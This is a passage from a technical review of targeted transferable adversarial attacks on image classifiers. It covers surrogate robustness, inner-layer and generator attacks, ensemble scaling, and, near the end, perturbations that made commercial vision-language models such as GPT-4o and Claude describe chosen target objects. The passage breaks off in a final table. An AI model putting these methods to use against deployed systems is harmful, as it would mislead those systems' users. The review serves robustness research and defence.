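where L is the cross-entropy loss, f is the surrogate, y* is the target class, y is the true class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks. The surrogate should see the target while the ten others still see the truth. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, and the victim was a new one that the attack had not used. Nakkiran also repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of image.

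| Attack | Target class on surrogate | Target class on victim | Correct labels after next-class training | Shifted labels after next-class training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at most 8 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

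The images that didn't transfer were also useless for learning the correct labels. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial images exploit "bugs", quirks of one network that are unrelated to the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and report that the new dataset falls on the trend line of their five-architecture test, which strengthens the evidence linking transfer to learnable patterns.

The table has another possible explanation, though. The second term of Nakkiran's loss rewards evidence for the true class, so the attack may have added true-class patterns that outweigh the target's patterns on other networks. That would also explain why next-class training on these images produced the shifted labels much more often, at 75.9 percent against 40.4. The experiment shows that the surrogate can classify an image as one class while its near-copies classify it as another, but the target's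 patterns may still be in the image.

Targeted transfer isn't always rare. In the table, the target class transferred for 52 to 83 percent of images under ordinary attacks, with ten classes and networks that differed only in their starting weights. The very low rates come from tests on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with varied architectures.

Two models can also learn different features from the same pixels. In an experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, more than 60 percent of attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic digit classifier. The researchers then added to the digits an artificial pattern that depended on a combination of pixels. Both models remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations, and fooling both at once required combining those perturbations.

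The training objective also affects transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares models trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: learning from labels, matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise (diffusion models). Non-robust features that were useful to one kind of model were of little use to the others, and attacks hardly transferred between kinds. This is evidence against the view of Ilyas and colleagues that such features simply belong to the data. Most victim models in transfer experiments learned from the same labels as the surrogate, which may make their features look more universal than they are.

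### The same mistake or a different one

If two networks share the patterns of the target class, they should make the same mistake on an adversarial image. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, counted how often this happens. They used only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and whose adversarial versions fooled the surrogate. The victim could then give the true class, the same wrong class as the surrogate, or a different wrong class.

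On three datasets with ten classes each, most of the victims' errors matched the surrogate's. Victims that were easier to fool also made matching errors more often, with a correlation above 0.99, though some of that correlation is automatic because matching errors made up most of the total. Errors that differed from the surrogate's never disappeared. Under one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs, they occurred for about 20 percent of the images even when the surrogate and victim had the same design and starting weights. Larger perturbations caused more matching errors but did not reduce the number of different ones.

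A test with 100 types of aircraft is closer to ImageNet. Untargeted attacks still often caused the same mistake in both networks. Targeted attacks did so less often, though still in more than the 1 percent of errors expected by chance. This fits the 2016 results, which suggested that networks agree most about the classes nearest to an image. An untargeted attack can move the image toward a similar aircraft, while a random target is usually further away.

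To explain the different mistakes, Waseda and colleagues suggest that one image can carry patterns of two wrong classes, with each network following the class whose patterns it weighs more heavily. They tested whether such images are possible by minimising

L(F₁, x′, y₁) + L(F₂, x′, y₂)

which pushes network F₁ towards class y₁ and network F₂ towards class y₂ with a single perturbation. This worked for over 90 percent of the images on CIFAR-10. They then trained new networks on these images, once with y₁ as the label and once with y₂. When F₁ and F₂ were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, the new networks got 50 to 54 percent of the ordinary test images right with the first set of labels and 59 percent with the second. The same images therefore contained learnable patterns of both classes.

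One result was very different. When F₁ was a ResNet-18 and F₂ a VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0 percent with VGG-16's labels, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2 percent, no better than guessing. The two designs may pick up different patterns, but a failed training run could also be the cause, since a ResNet-18 reached 53.7 percent in the same test on STL-10.

The experiment shows that two networks can disagree in this way when an attacker uses the gradients of both to make them disagree. It doesn't show how often ordinary targeted attacks fail for this reason, and Waseda and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms.

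They also expected an ensemble attack to reduce different mistakes, because it should favour patterns that several networks share. They made 5,000 targeted images on ResNet-18, alone or together with DenseNet-121, and tested them on VGG-16.

| Surrogates | Images that fooled ResNet-18 | Same mistake on VGG-16 | Different mistake on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 426 (9%) | 250 (5%) |
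| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 842 (28%) | 216 (7%) |

The number of different mistakes fell slightly, which Waseda and colleagues take as support. But different mistakes became a little more common as a share of the images that fooled ResNet-18. The second surrogate helped mainly because fewer images left VGG-16 unaffected. On this evidence, a targeted attack on a small dataset usually fails because it affects the victim model too little, and less often because of confusion between several wrong classes.

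### A surrogate with a little robustness

If standard networks share only some of their features, a better surrogate would be one whose features nearly all networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones and found that attacks from robust surrogates transferred better, up to a point. The same researchers, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, tested this at length in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), using ResNet-50s adversarially trained with ten budgets from 0 to 5.

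These training budgets limit the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, would change each value by only about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the attack may change each value by up to 16.

Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and used each class as a target once. The attack ran for 300 iterations and combined momentum, resizing and blurring. The table shows how often the victim predicted the target class. The attack used the logit loss in every row except the one for cross-entropy.

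| Victim | Training budget 0 | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| The same eight, with cross-entropy | 12.8% | 53.5% | 61.2% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
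| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

With the logit loss, attacks on convolutional victims succeeded most often when the surrogate's training budget was 0.1. Success fell when the budget rose to 1, and fell further above that. For the transformers, the best budget was higher, roughly 0.5 to 1. Attacks from the standard surrogate almost never produced the target class on CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, without ImageNet's labels.

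The standard surrogate did unusually well on Inception v3, where Zhao and colleagues had reached only 9.4 percent with the logit loss. Springer and colleagues resized images by factors from 3/4 to 4/3, a much wider range than in the original input diversity method, and also flipped them at random, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison between surrogates is still fair, because they used the same attack on all of them.

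Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to the features the surrogate uses. In their view, a standard network relies on many non-robust features that few other networks use, while a slightly robust one relies on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. A more robust surrogate uses so few non-robust features that its attacks no longer alter the ones standard victims use.

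They tested this by comparing representations, the values in a network's last layer before the logits. The attack altered one photograph until the surrogate's representation of it resembled that of another. They then measured the cosine similarity between the victim's representations of the altered photograph and the other one, and averaged it over 9,900 pairs.

| Victim | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
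|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

Even a training budget of 0.01 raised the cosine on all 12 victims in the full test, and the cosine peaks near the budgets that work best for targeted attacks. But only the changes within a row are very informative. CLIP's cosine is already 0.529 with the standard surrogate, even though targeted attacks from that surrogate almost never succeed, so CLIP probably gives any two photographs fairly similar representations.

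### Smoothness against gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same curve without assuming that slight robustness makes features more universal. They argue that adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but also turns the surrogate's gradient away from the victim's, which hurts transfer.

The smoothing follows from what adversarial training minimises. For a training budget r, this is the worst loss within a distance r of the image. Near a local minimum of the loss, the slope is about zero, so only the curvature matters:

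max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ½ · σ · r²

Here σ is the largest curvature of the loss at the image. The second term penalizes curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. With σ = 40, the penalty is 0.2 for a budget of 0.1 and 20 for a budget of 1.

Zhang and colleagues measured the surrogates' curvature and the cosine similarity between their gradients and the victims' on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, because the networks were already very smooth. Cosine similarity fell gradually over the whole range of budgets. At small budgets, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss in similarity, so transfer improves. At larger budgets, similarity keeps falling but there is little smoothness left to gain, so transfer gets worse.

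Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient similarity falls because adversarial images don't look like natural data, so the surrogate in effect trains on a different dataset from the victim. To test this, they trained surrogates on data altered in other ways. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels, and label smoothing moves some of the true label's probability to the other classes. Both lowered gradient similarity a lot. They also tried methods that leave the data alone. Two penalise large derivatives of the loss or the logits with respect to the pixels. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly.

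The table gives targeted success at a budget of 16, averaged over four victims per dataset. The attack was PGD, without momentum or resizing.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 78% | 89% |
| Penalty on loss derivatives | 89% | 89% |
| Penalty on logit derivatives | 91% | 84% |
| SAM | 94% | 69% |
| SAM and penalty on logit derivatives | 99% | 89% |
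| Label smoothing, strongest setting | 22% | 3% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 4% | 2% |

Smoothness alone doesn't make a surrogate's attacks transfer well. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but their attacks transferred far worse, presumably because their gradients became less aligned with the victims'. Across the surrogates, curvature and gradient cosine similarity together explained 69 to 92 percent of the variance in success, depending on the victim and the attack budget. Those figures may slightly overstate the support for the theory, since many of the surrogates differ only in the strength of one setting.

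A better surrogate also improved targeted transfer more than momentum did. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, momentum raised targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 70.8 to 76.1 percent. SAM raised it to 93.4 percent without momentum, and adding the penalty on logit derivatives raised it to 97.2 percent.

### Telling the two readings apart

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. For example, Springer and colleagues found that targeted success against victims with strong adversarial training kept rising as the surrogate became more robust. The decline against standard victims therefore comes from a mismatch between the two models, not simply from highly robust models being bad surrogates. Springer and colleagues can describe this mismatch as one of features, and Zhang and colleagues as one of gradients.

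Comparing attack budgets also doesn't show whether smoothness or robust features explain the better transfer. On ImageNette, adversarial training of the surrogate hardly changed the average targeted rate at a budget of 4, which stayed at about 2 percent. It raised the rate from 10 to 28 percent at a budget of 8, and from 33 to 89 percent at 16. Zhang and colleagues would expect this, because a smooth loss matters more when the image moves further. But robust features are by definition hard to alter with small changes, so an attack that relies on them would also need a larger budget.

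If slight adversarial training gave the surrogate more features in common with the victim, it should also raise the cosine similarity between their gradients. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 was 0.141. It was 0.139 with slight adversarial training of the ResNet-18, while SAM raised it to 0.196. Slight adversarial training therefore improved transfer without aligning the gradients better, at least at the original image.

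This is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' representation test, unless the test partly measures how well the attack works. To make one photograph resemble another, the attack follows the surrogate's gradients for hundreds of steps. A smoother surrogate gives steadier gradients, so the resulting image could transfer better even if the surrogate has no more features in common with other models.

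When Springer and colleagues raised the training budget from 0.1 to 1, success with the logit loss fell on all eight convolutional victims, but success with cross-entropy rose on six of them. The surrogates and victims were the same in both cases, so shared features alone can't explain the difference. The training budget at which success peaks must depend partly on how the attack uses the surrogate. This may be because robust networks are less confident, which would make cross-entropy push against more competing classes, much as a higher temperature does.

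The difference between victims is easier to explain by shared features than by the surrogate's smoothness. A surrogate is equally smooth for every victim, yet the best training budget was about 0.1 for convolutional networks and up to 1 for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues can say that gradient similarity falls more slowly for some victims, but that doesn't explain why it does. If transformers and convolutional networks share mostly robust features, a more robust surrogate should suit a transformer better.

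Smoothness therefore seems the better explanation for the rise of the curve, while lost features are a plausible reason for the later fall in gradient similarity. The penalty on loss derivatives complicates Zhang and colleagues' account of that fall, because it lowered the cosine with VGG-16 by 0.002, exactly as much as slight adversarial training did, without changing the training data. Both methods discourage the network from using features that small changes can reverse, but so does the penalty on logit derivatives, which raised the cosine by 0.044.

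## Adding target-class images or more surrogates

Slight adversarial training improves the gradient of a single surrogate. An attacker can also add information that this gradient lacks, either from photographs of the target class or from the gradients of other networks. Photographs improved targeted transfer a lot when researchers first used them on ImageNet, but researchers later found that a plain logit attack does about as well without them if it runs for enough iterations. In tests with up to 64 surrogates, by contrast, targeted success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of surrogates doubled.

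### Small classifiers on inner layers

A network turns pixels into logits layer by layer, and the attacks so far all took their gradient from the final output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, attacked an inner layer instead. They cut the surrogate off after layer l and trained a small classifier on that layer's output, f_l(x), to tell one class from all the others. The attack then changes the image to raise the small classifier's probability for the target class y*:

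max over δ of p(y* | f_l(x + δ))

This is the feature distribution attack, or FDA. It needs a separate small classifier for every target class, each trained on the whole ImageNet training set. The surrogate was already trained on those images, so the data aren't new, but each small classifier takes the surrogate's features from before its last layers.

A variant called FDA+ms also lowers the probability of the original class. Another, FDA+fd, rewards any movement of the features away from where they started:

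max over δ of p(y* | f_l(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖₂ / ‖f_l(x)‖₂

The main test used the usual budget of 16, ten steps, and a random target for each photograph. The results include only photographs that both networks classified correctly before the attack. All attacks in the table are targeted and use momentum. Each cell gives the victim's error rate followed by the targeted success rate, both in percent.

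| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| FDA | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
| FDA+ms | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
| FDA+fd | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

In transfers from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, FDA+fd reached the target class fourteen times as often as MI-FGSM. Of the errors FDA+fd caused on ResNet-50, 38 percent were predictions of the target class, compared with 5 percent for MI-FGSM. FDA+ms caused more errors than FDA+fd but hit the target less often, so pushing an image out of its own class is not enough to move it into the target class.

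FDA+fd succeeds even though Inkawhich and colleagues set η to one millionth. The attack minimises −log p, whose derivative with respect to the small classifier's logit is p − 1. At p = 0.99 the magnitude of this derivative is still about ten thousand times η, so the extra term should hardly matter until p is within roughly a millionth of 1, which takes a logit of about 14. By then the main gradient has almost vanished, and the extra term dominates. Its gradient points along the change the features have already undergone, so the attack continues in the same direction. If this is right, part of the gain comes from better optimisation and not from the inner layer.

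The MI-FGSM baseline was also weak because it ran for ten steps on cross-entropy, without random resizing. When transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Zhao and colleagues slightly beat FDA+fd with 20 steps of cross-entropy plus resizing and blurring. With 300 steps of the logit loss, their attack reached the target three times as often.

They also compared their attacks with a later version of FDA, which combines four inner layers with the surrogate's own cross-entropy. Its code wasn't public, so they used the one setting in which they could match its published test. Each attack started from random noise, with no limit on the perturbation, and aimed at a random class. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the FDA version succeeded 65.8 percent of the time, plain cross-entropy 69.3 percent and the logit loss 84.1 percent. Attacks with unlimited perturbations have little practical use,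 but the result makes it doubtful that FDA's extra classifiers are worth training.

### How deep to aim

The choice of layer matters a great deal. In a smaller test with ten classes, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked up to 14 layers of each surrogate, from fairly early ones to the logits. The best layer was at the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121, and near the end of the third of four groups of layers in ResNet-50. For each surrogate, the same layer worked best against both victims, so an attacker can find it by testing on a second network of their own.

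Attacks on the surrogate's early layers often made victim models misclassify images, but seldom as the target class. To see why, the researchers also trained small classifiers on the victims' layers and measured how much each attack raised the target class's probability at each layer. Attacks on early layers raised it most in early layers and less in later ones. Attacks on the last layers raised it most at the end of the surrogate, but not necessarily at the end of the victim. The best attacks raised it throughout both networks.

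Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold features that suit the task, while later layers adapt those features to one particular network. They compared the small classifiers' predictions with the surrogate's own on 500 images and found that agreement rises sharply just after the best layer to attack. Agreement has to rise with depth anyway, because deeper features are closer to the output, so their evidence is the location of the sharp rise, which they show in three networks. Still, the deepest attack also used a small classifier, placed on the logits, and it transferred worse than the attack on the best layer, so adding a classifier can't be the whole explanation for better transfer.

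With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the best layer gave only 2.3 percent, compared with 18 percent for ResNet-50 and 34 percent for DenseNet-121. VGG-19's layers also separate the classes less clearly, judging by the number of small steps needed to move an image's features from its own class into another. An attack on VGG-19 may therefore reach the target class's region but stay close to neighbouring classes.

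### A generator for each target class

TTP uses photographs of the target class more directly. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, the generator, to turn any photograph into an adversarial version in one pass. Training uses the surrogate's outputs on these adversarial images. Once the generator is trained, the attack needs no gradients, but each target class requires its own generator.

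As Zhao and colleagues describe it, training matches altered images to real photographs of the target. Globally, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Locally, it preserves the similarities between neighbouring images. It also rotates, crops, flips and recolours images so that the perturbations don't depend on exact positions.

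Matching distributions constrains the generator more than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the surrogate gives "fire truck" a probability of 1. A real photograph of a fire truck may also raise the probability of "tow truck" or "ambulance", and a generator trained to match real photographs should learn this pattern too. Other networks have probably learned the same resemblances, which may be why the method transfers.

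Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit attack on ten target classes. The surrogate was either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
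| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and a budget of 16, TTP, which uses target-class photographs, scores about four to six points higher than the logit attack. With four surrogates, the logit attack scores higher. It gains about 25 points from the extra networks, while TTP gains only 11 to 13, presumably because its generator had already learned from the photographs some of what the extra networks would have added.

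### What happens at half the budget

At a budget of 8, TTP loses its lead even with one surrogate. Zhao and colleagues expected this because TTP's perturbations look like parts of the target class, and they suspected that such patterns need a larger budget. With a budget of 16, an attack can raise one pixel by 16 and lower its neighbour by 16, changing the difference between them by up to 32. Halving the budget halves that contrast, while the photograph's own textures stay just as strong. The logit attack computes a new perturbation for each photograph, so it can use faint details of that image that a general pattern would not.

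The numbers only partly fit this explanation. On DenseNet-121, TTP lost 53 percent of its success rate and the logit attack lost 41 percent. On VGG-16 the two attacks ended up level, at 46.7 and 46.8, so with a single surrogate only one victim model shows a clear reversal. The four-surrogate results are more convincing, with gaps of 29 and 21 points. Another possible cause is the perturbation budget used in training. A generator trained for a budget of 16 and then clipped to 8 would do worse than one trained for 8.

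A surrogate's gradient already contains something like a picture of the target class, so an attack can produce visible target patterns without target photographs. Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack on a plain grey image, once for each of the 1,000 classes, and added each resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this produced the target class 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for cross-entropy. The logit perturbations also showed recognisable traces of the target class.

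They infer that targeted transfer depends on meaningful features that people would also recognise, whereas untargeted transfer can work with non-robust ones. This is consistent with the success of slightly robust surrogates, but they overstate it. The grey-image perturbations made with ResNet-50 worked only 22.8 percent of the time, apparently when tested on ResNet-50 itself. An attack fitted to each photograph almost always succeeds there. Most of a normal targeted attack's effect at this budget must therefore depend on the photograph as well as the target.

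### A bound on the victim's error

M3D, another generator, is trained in a way that accounts for disagreement between models. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2023), which introduced it, argues that error on the victim can't exceed error on the surrogate plus the disagreement between models.

A simple form of this follows from counting. Let eₛ and eᵥ be the shares of altered images for which the surrogate and the victim fail to give the target class, and let d(s, v) be the share on which their answers differ. Whenever the victim misses the target, either the surrogate misses it too, or the surrogate gives the target and the victim gives something else. Therefore

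eᵥ ≤ eₛ + d(s, v)

If the surrogate does not predict the target class for 3 percent of the images and the two models disagree on 40 percent, the victim must predict the target class for at least 57 percent.

In this form the bound isn't much help. The attacker can't measure d(s, v) without the victim, and when an attack always succeeds on the surrogate, eₛ is zero and d(s, v) equals the victim's error, so the bound restates the problem. M3D makes the bound more useful by replacing d(s, v) with the largest disagreement between any two models in a family that is supposed to include the victim. The attacker can estimate this quantity by training models. M3D trains two surrogates to disagree as much as possible about the generator's images while still classifying real photographs correctly. Meanwhile, it trains the generator to make both surrogates predict the target class.

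Ordinary ensemble attacks use whatever disagreement exists among their surrogates. M3D trains against the worst disagreement it can find, which is sensible when the victim is unknown. The guarantee still depends on the victim belonging to the family, and two altered copies of a ResNet may never disagree in the way a ResNet and a transformer do.

### What averaging cancels

The gradient of one surrogate combines a part that other networks share with a part specific to that network. When the attacker averages the gradients of several surrogates, the shared parts add up, while the network-specific parts mostly cancel because they point in different directions. This is why the first ensembles in 2016 could make a chosen label transfer at all.

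The effect is easy to calculate for a single step. Suppose T surrogates have gradients of length 1, with a cosine of cₛ between any two of them and a cosine of cᵥ between each one and the victim. The average then has a squared length of cₛ + (1 − cₛ)/T, and its cosine with the victim's gradient is

cᵥ / √( cₛ + (1 − cₛ)/T )

Every row of the table uses cᵥ = 0.02, and the rows differ in how similar the surrogates are to each other. The first two rows roughly match the cosines measured in 2016, and the last is a hypothetical case with nearly identical surrogates.

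| Cosine between surrogates | 1 surrogate | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (unrelated) | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| 0.035 (all ResNets) | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| 0.30 (near copies) | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.037 |

Averaging surrogates doesn't cancel what they share but the victim lacks, however many are used. Even an unlimited number of near-copies gives a lower cosine with the victim than four unrelated surrogates.

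Separately trained ResNets are far from near copies, though. In this calculation, four of them do almost as well as four unrelated networks. This agrees with the test by Zhao and colleagues, in which four ResNets reached the target on VGG-16 97.7 percent of the time, although their test doesn't rule out that ResNet-18 by itself was also a better surrogate than ResNet-50. The disadvantage of using one family becomes serious only with dozens of surrogates.

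Saving copies of one network during training produces many surrogates with less compute than training each one separately. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds an ensemble from such copies instead of from networks with different designs. Copies from neighbouring stages of training probably have much in common that other networks don't share, so how well this works should depend on how far apart the stages are.

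### Sixty-four surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use fewer than ten surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks*, Chuan Liu (not the Yanpei Liu of the 2016 experiment), Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64. Their pool includes AlexNet, VGGs, ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers. The seven victims include Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, which are not in the pool.

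The main experiment is targeted. It takes 100 photographs from the NIPS 2017 set and tries to turn them into a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird, at a budget of 8. The surrogates are random draws of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Liu and colleagues found that the success rate on each victim rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

success rate = a · log₂ T + C

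C is the rate with one surrogate, since log₂ 1 = 0, and a is the gain from each doubling of the number of surrogates. According to Liu and colleagues, a depends only on the victim's architecture once the target class is fixed, while C also varies with the attack's settings.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one surrogate reaches the target 5 percent of the time and 64 reach it 65 percent of the time. There are six doublings between 1 and 64, so a is 10 points. The formula predicts 75 percent with 128 surrogates, 85 percent with 256, and an impossible 105 percent with 1,024. Growth therefore has to slow by about 720 surrogates, where the formula reaches 100 percent.

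Even inside the tested range, the line is only approximate. The mean squared errors of the fits lie between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the target class, so the measured rates typically differ from the line by 5 to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also report that results vary widely with few surrogates, because the outcome then depends on which ones are drawn.

The cosine calculation offers one reason why a straight line might appear. With unrelated surrogates, each doubling of their number between 4 and 64 adds a nearly constant amount to the cosine, between 0.014 and 0.019. The gain then falls to 0.014 from 64 to 128 surrogates and 0.009 from 128 to 256. The calculation applies only to the first step, and success isn't proportional to the cosine, but it suggests that the experiment may have covered the steepest part of a curve that flattens soon afterwards.

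Liu and colleagues' own theorem is less helpful. Under the assumption that the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the victim, the expected loss on a new model exceeds its minimum by about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. For a 224 by 224 image and 64 surrogates, that gap is 1,176, while the losses in their experiments lie between 0 and 10. They say the theorem is only a sign of convergence, and a gap that shrinks as 1/T would not follow a straight line in log T.

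They also write that the victim's loss falls exponentially with the number of surrogates. But the loss falls in a straight line when the number of surrogates is on a logarithmic axis, which means nearly the opposite, since each equal drop in loss requires twice as many models.

### When more surrogates stop helping

The straight line depends on how the attack combines the surrogates. When Liu and colleagues used MI-FGSM on the combined logits, success still rose with more surrogates, but it lagged and didn't follow the line. They blame conflicting gradients, where a step that helps against one network undoes progress against another. Networks also differ in the scale of their logits, so a few may dominate the sum.

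Their main attack, SSA-CWA, goes through the surrogates one at a time, moving the image a small step for each. Each step uses a gradient averaged over copies of the image with altered frequencies. After a full round, the attack adds the net change to a second running sum and moves the image along the sign of that sum. With 64 surrogates and 40 rounds, it needs at least 2,560 averaged gradients per image, each requiring one gradient per altered copy, while MI-FGSM on one surrogate needs only ten gradients in total.

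A larger draw is also more likely to include a model similar to the victim. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) notes that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and victim are more alike. ResNeXt is a modified ResNet, and seven of the 64 surrogates are ordinary or wide ResNets. A single random surrogate has an 11 percent chance of being one of those seven, while a draw of eight has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Some of the measured gain therefore probably comes from including similar models, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the cancelling of gradient parts specific to individual surrogates. *TransferBench*, which presents a framework for testing ensemble attacks, argues more broadly that earlier evaluations ignored how the choice of surrogates affects transfer.

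In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), targeted success also rose as the number of surrogates increased from 4 to 10 to 20. With 20, it was almost perfect within 50 queries to the victim. But the attack used the victim's responses to adjust the weight given to each surrogate, so the result isn't evidence about transfer alone.

Saturation is a different problem. Once an attack succeeds nearly every time, adding surrogates can't raise its success rate much, and different attacks score about the same. Zhao and colleagues saw this in their easier ensemble test and again in the comparison with TTP, where the logit attack led on DenseNet-121 by only 6.5 points at a budget of 16 but by 29 points at a budget of 8.

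Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2 for untargeted attacks, because success rates quickly reached 100 percent at larger budgets. Targeted attacks still had room to improve at 8. So even with dozens of surrogates, causing a chosen error takes a much larger change to the image than causing an arbitrary one.

### Defences and vision-language models

The same targeted attack on six defended models also improved steadily with more surrogates, all of them ordinary networks. Using many surrogates instead of one raised success by more than 70 percent on HGD, the denoising defence, by more than 30 percent on DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image, and by more than 20 percent on the two adversarially trained victims. Ordinary networks seem to have less in common with robust ones, so an average of ordinary networks should be a poorer guide to a robust victim.

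The perturbations also became easier to recognise as the ensemble grew. With all 64 surrogates and a very large perturbation budget of 64, Liu and colleagues could make out fur for the cat, antlers for the deer and tyres for the car. Averaging many networks, without using photographs of the target class, thus seems to produce the same sort of pattern that TTP learns from data. That would explain why the photographs added so little once Zhao and colleagues had four surrogates.

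Liu and colleagues combined target images with more surrogates to attack commercial vision-language models from around 2024, which describe images in words. Their surrogates were 12 image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. The attack moved the encoders' representation of the photograph towards that of a real picture of the target, instead of raising a logit. It counted as a success if the model's description mentioned the target at all. The table averages their success rates over the five target classes.

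| Victim | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% |

These rates are very high for targeted attacks on models whose internals the attackers couldn't see. But the test is lenient, because a description that mentions both the original object and the target counts as a success, and the five targets are broad, everyday categories. Success also varied by target. At a budget of 16, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a cat for 99 percent of the images with cat as the target, but a car for only 52 percent of those with car as the target. Cars had the lowest success rate on every victim model at both budgets.

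## Targeted transfer rates in 2026

By 2026, an attacker with one ordinary surrogate could often make an unseen ImageNet network predict a chosen class, but the success rate depended heavily on the attack. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Po+Trip made VGG-16 predict the target class for 5.0 percent of the images, while M3D did so for 89.2 percent. The transformer ViT was harder to attack, and the best attack succeeded on 41.5 percent of the images. Almost every attack failed against the adversarially trained network.

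### Six attacks in one benchmark

The targeted tests run for 300 iterations with a budget of 16, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the share of images that each network classified as the target class. The last column averages the rates for the seven ordinary victims, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average of seven victims |
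|---|---|---|---|---|---|
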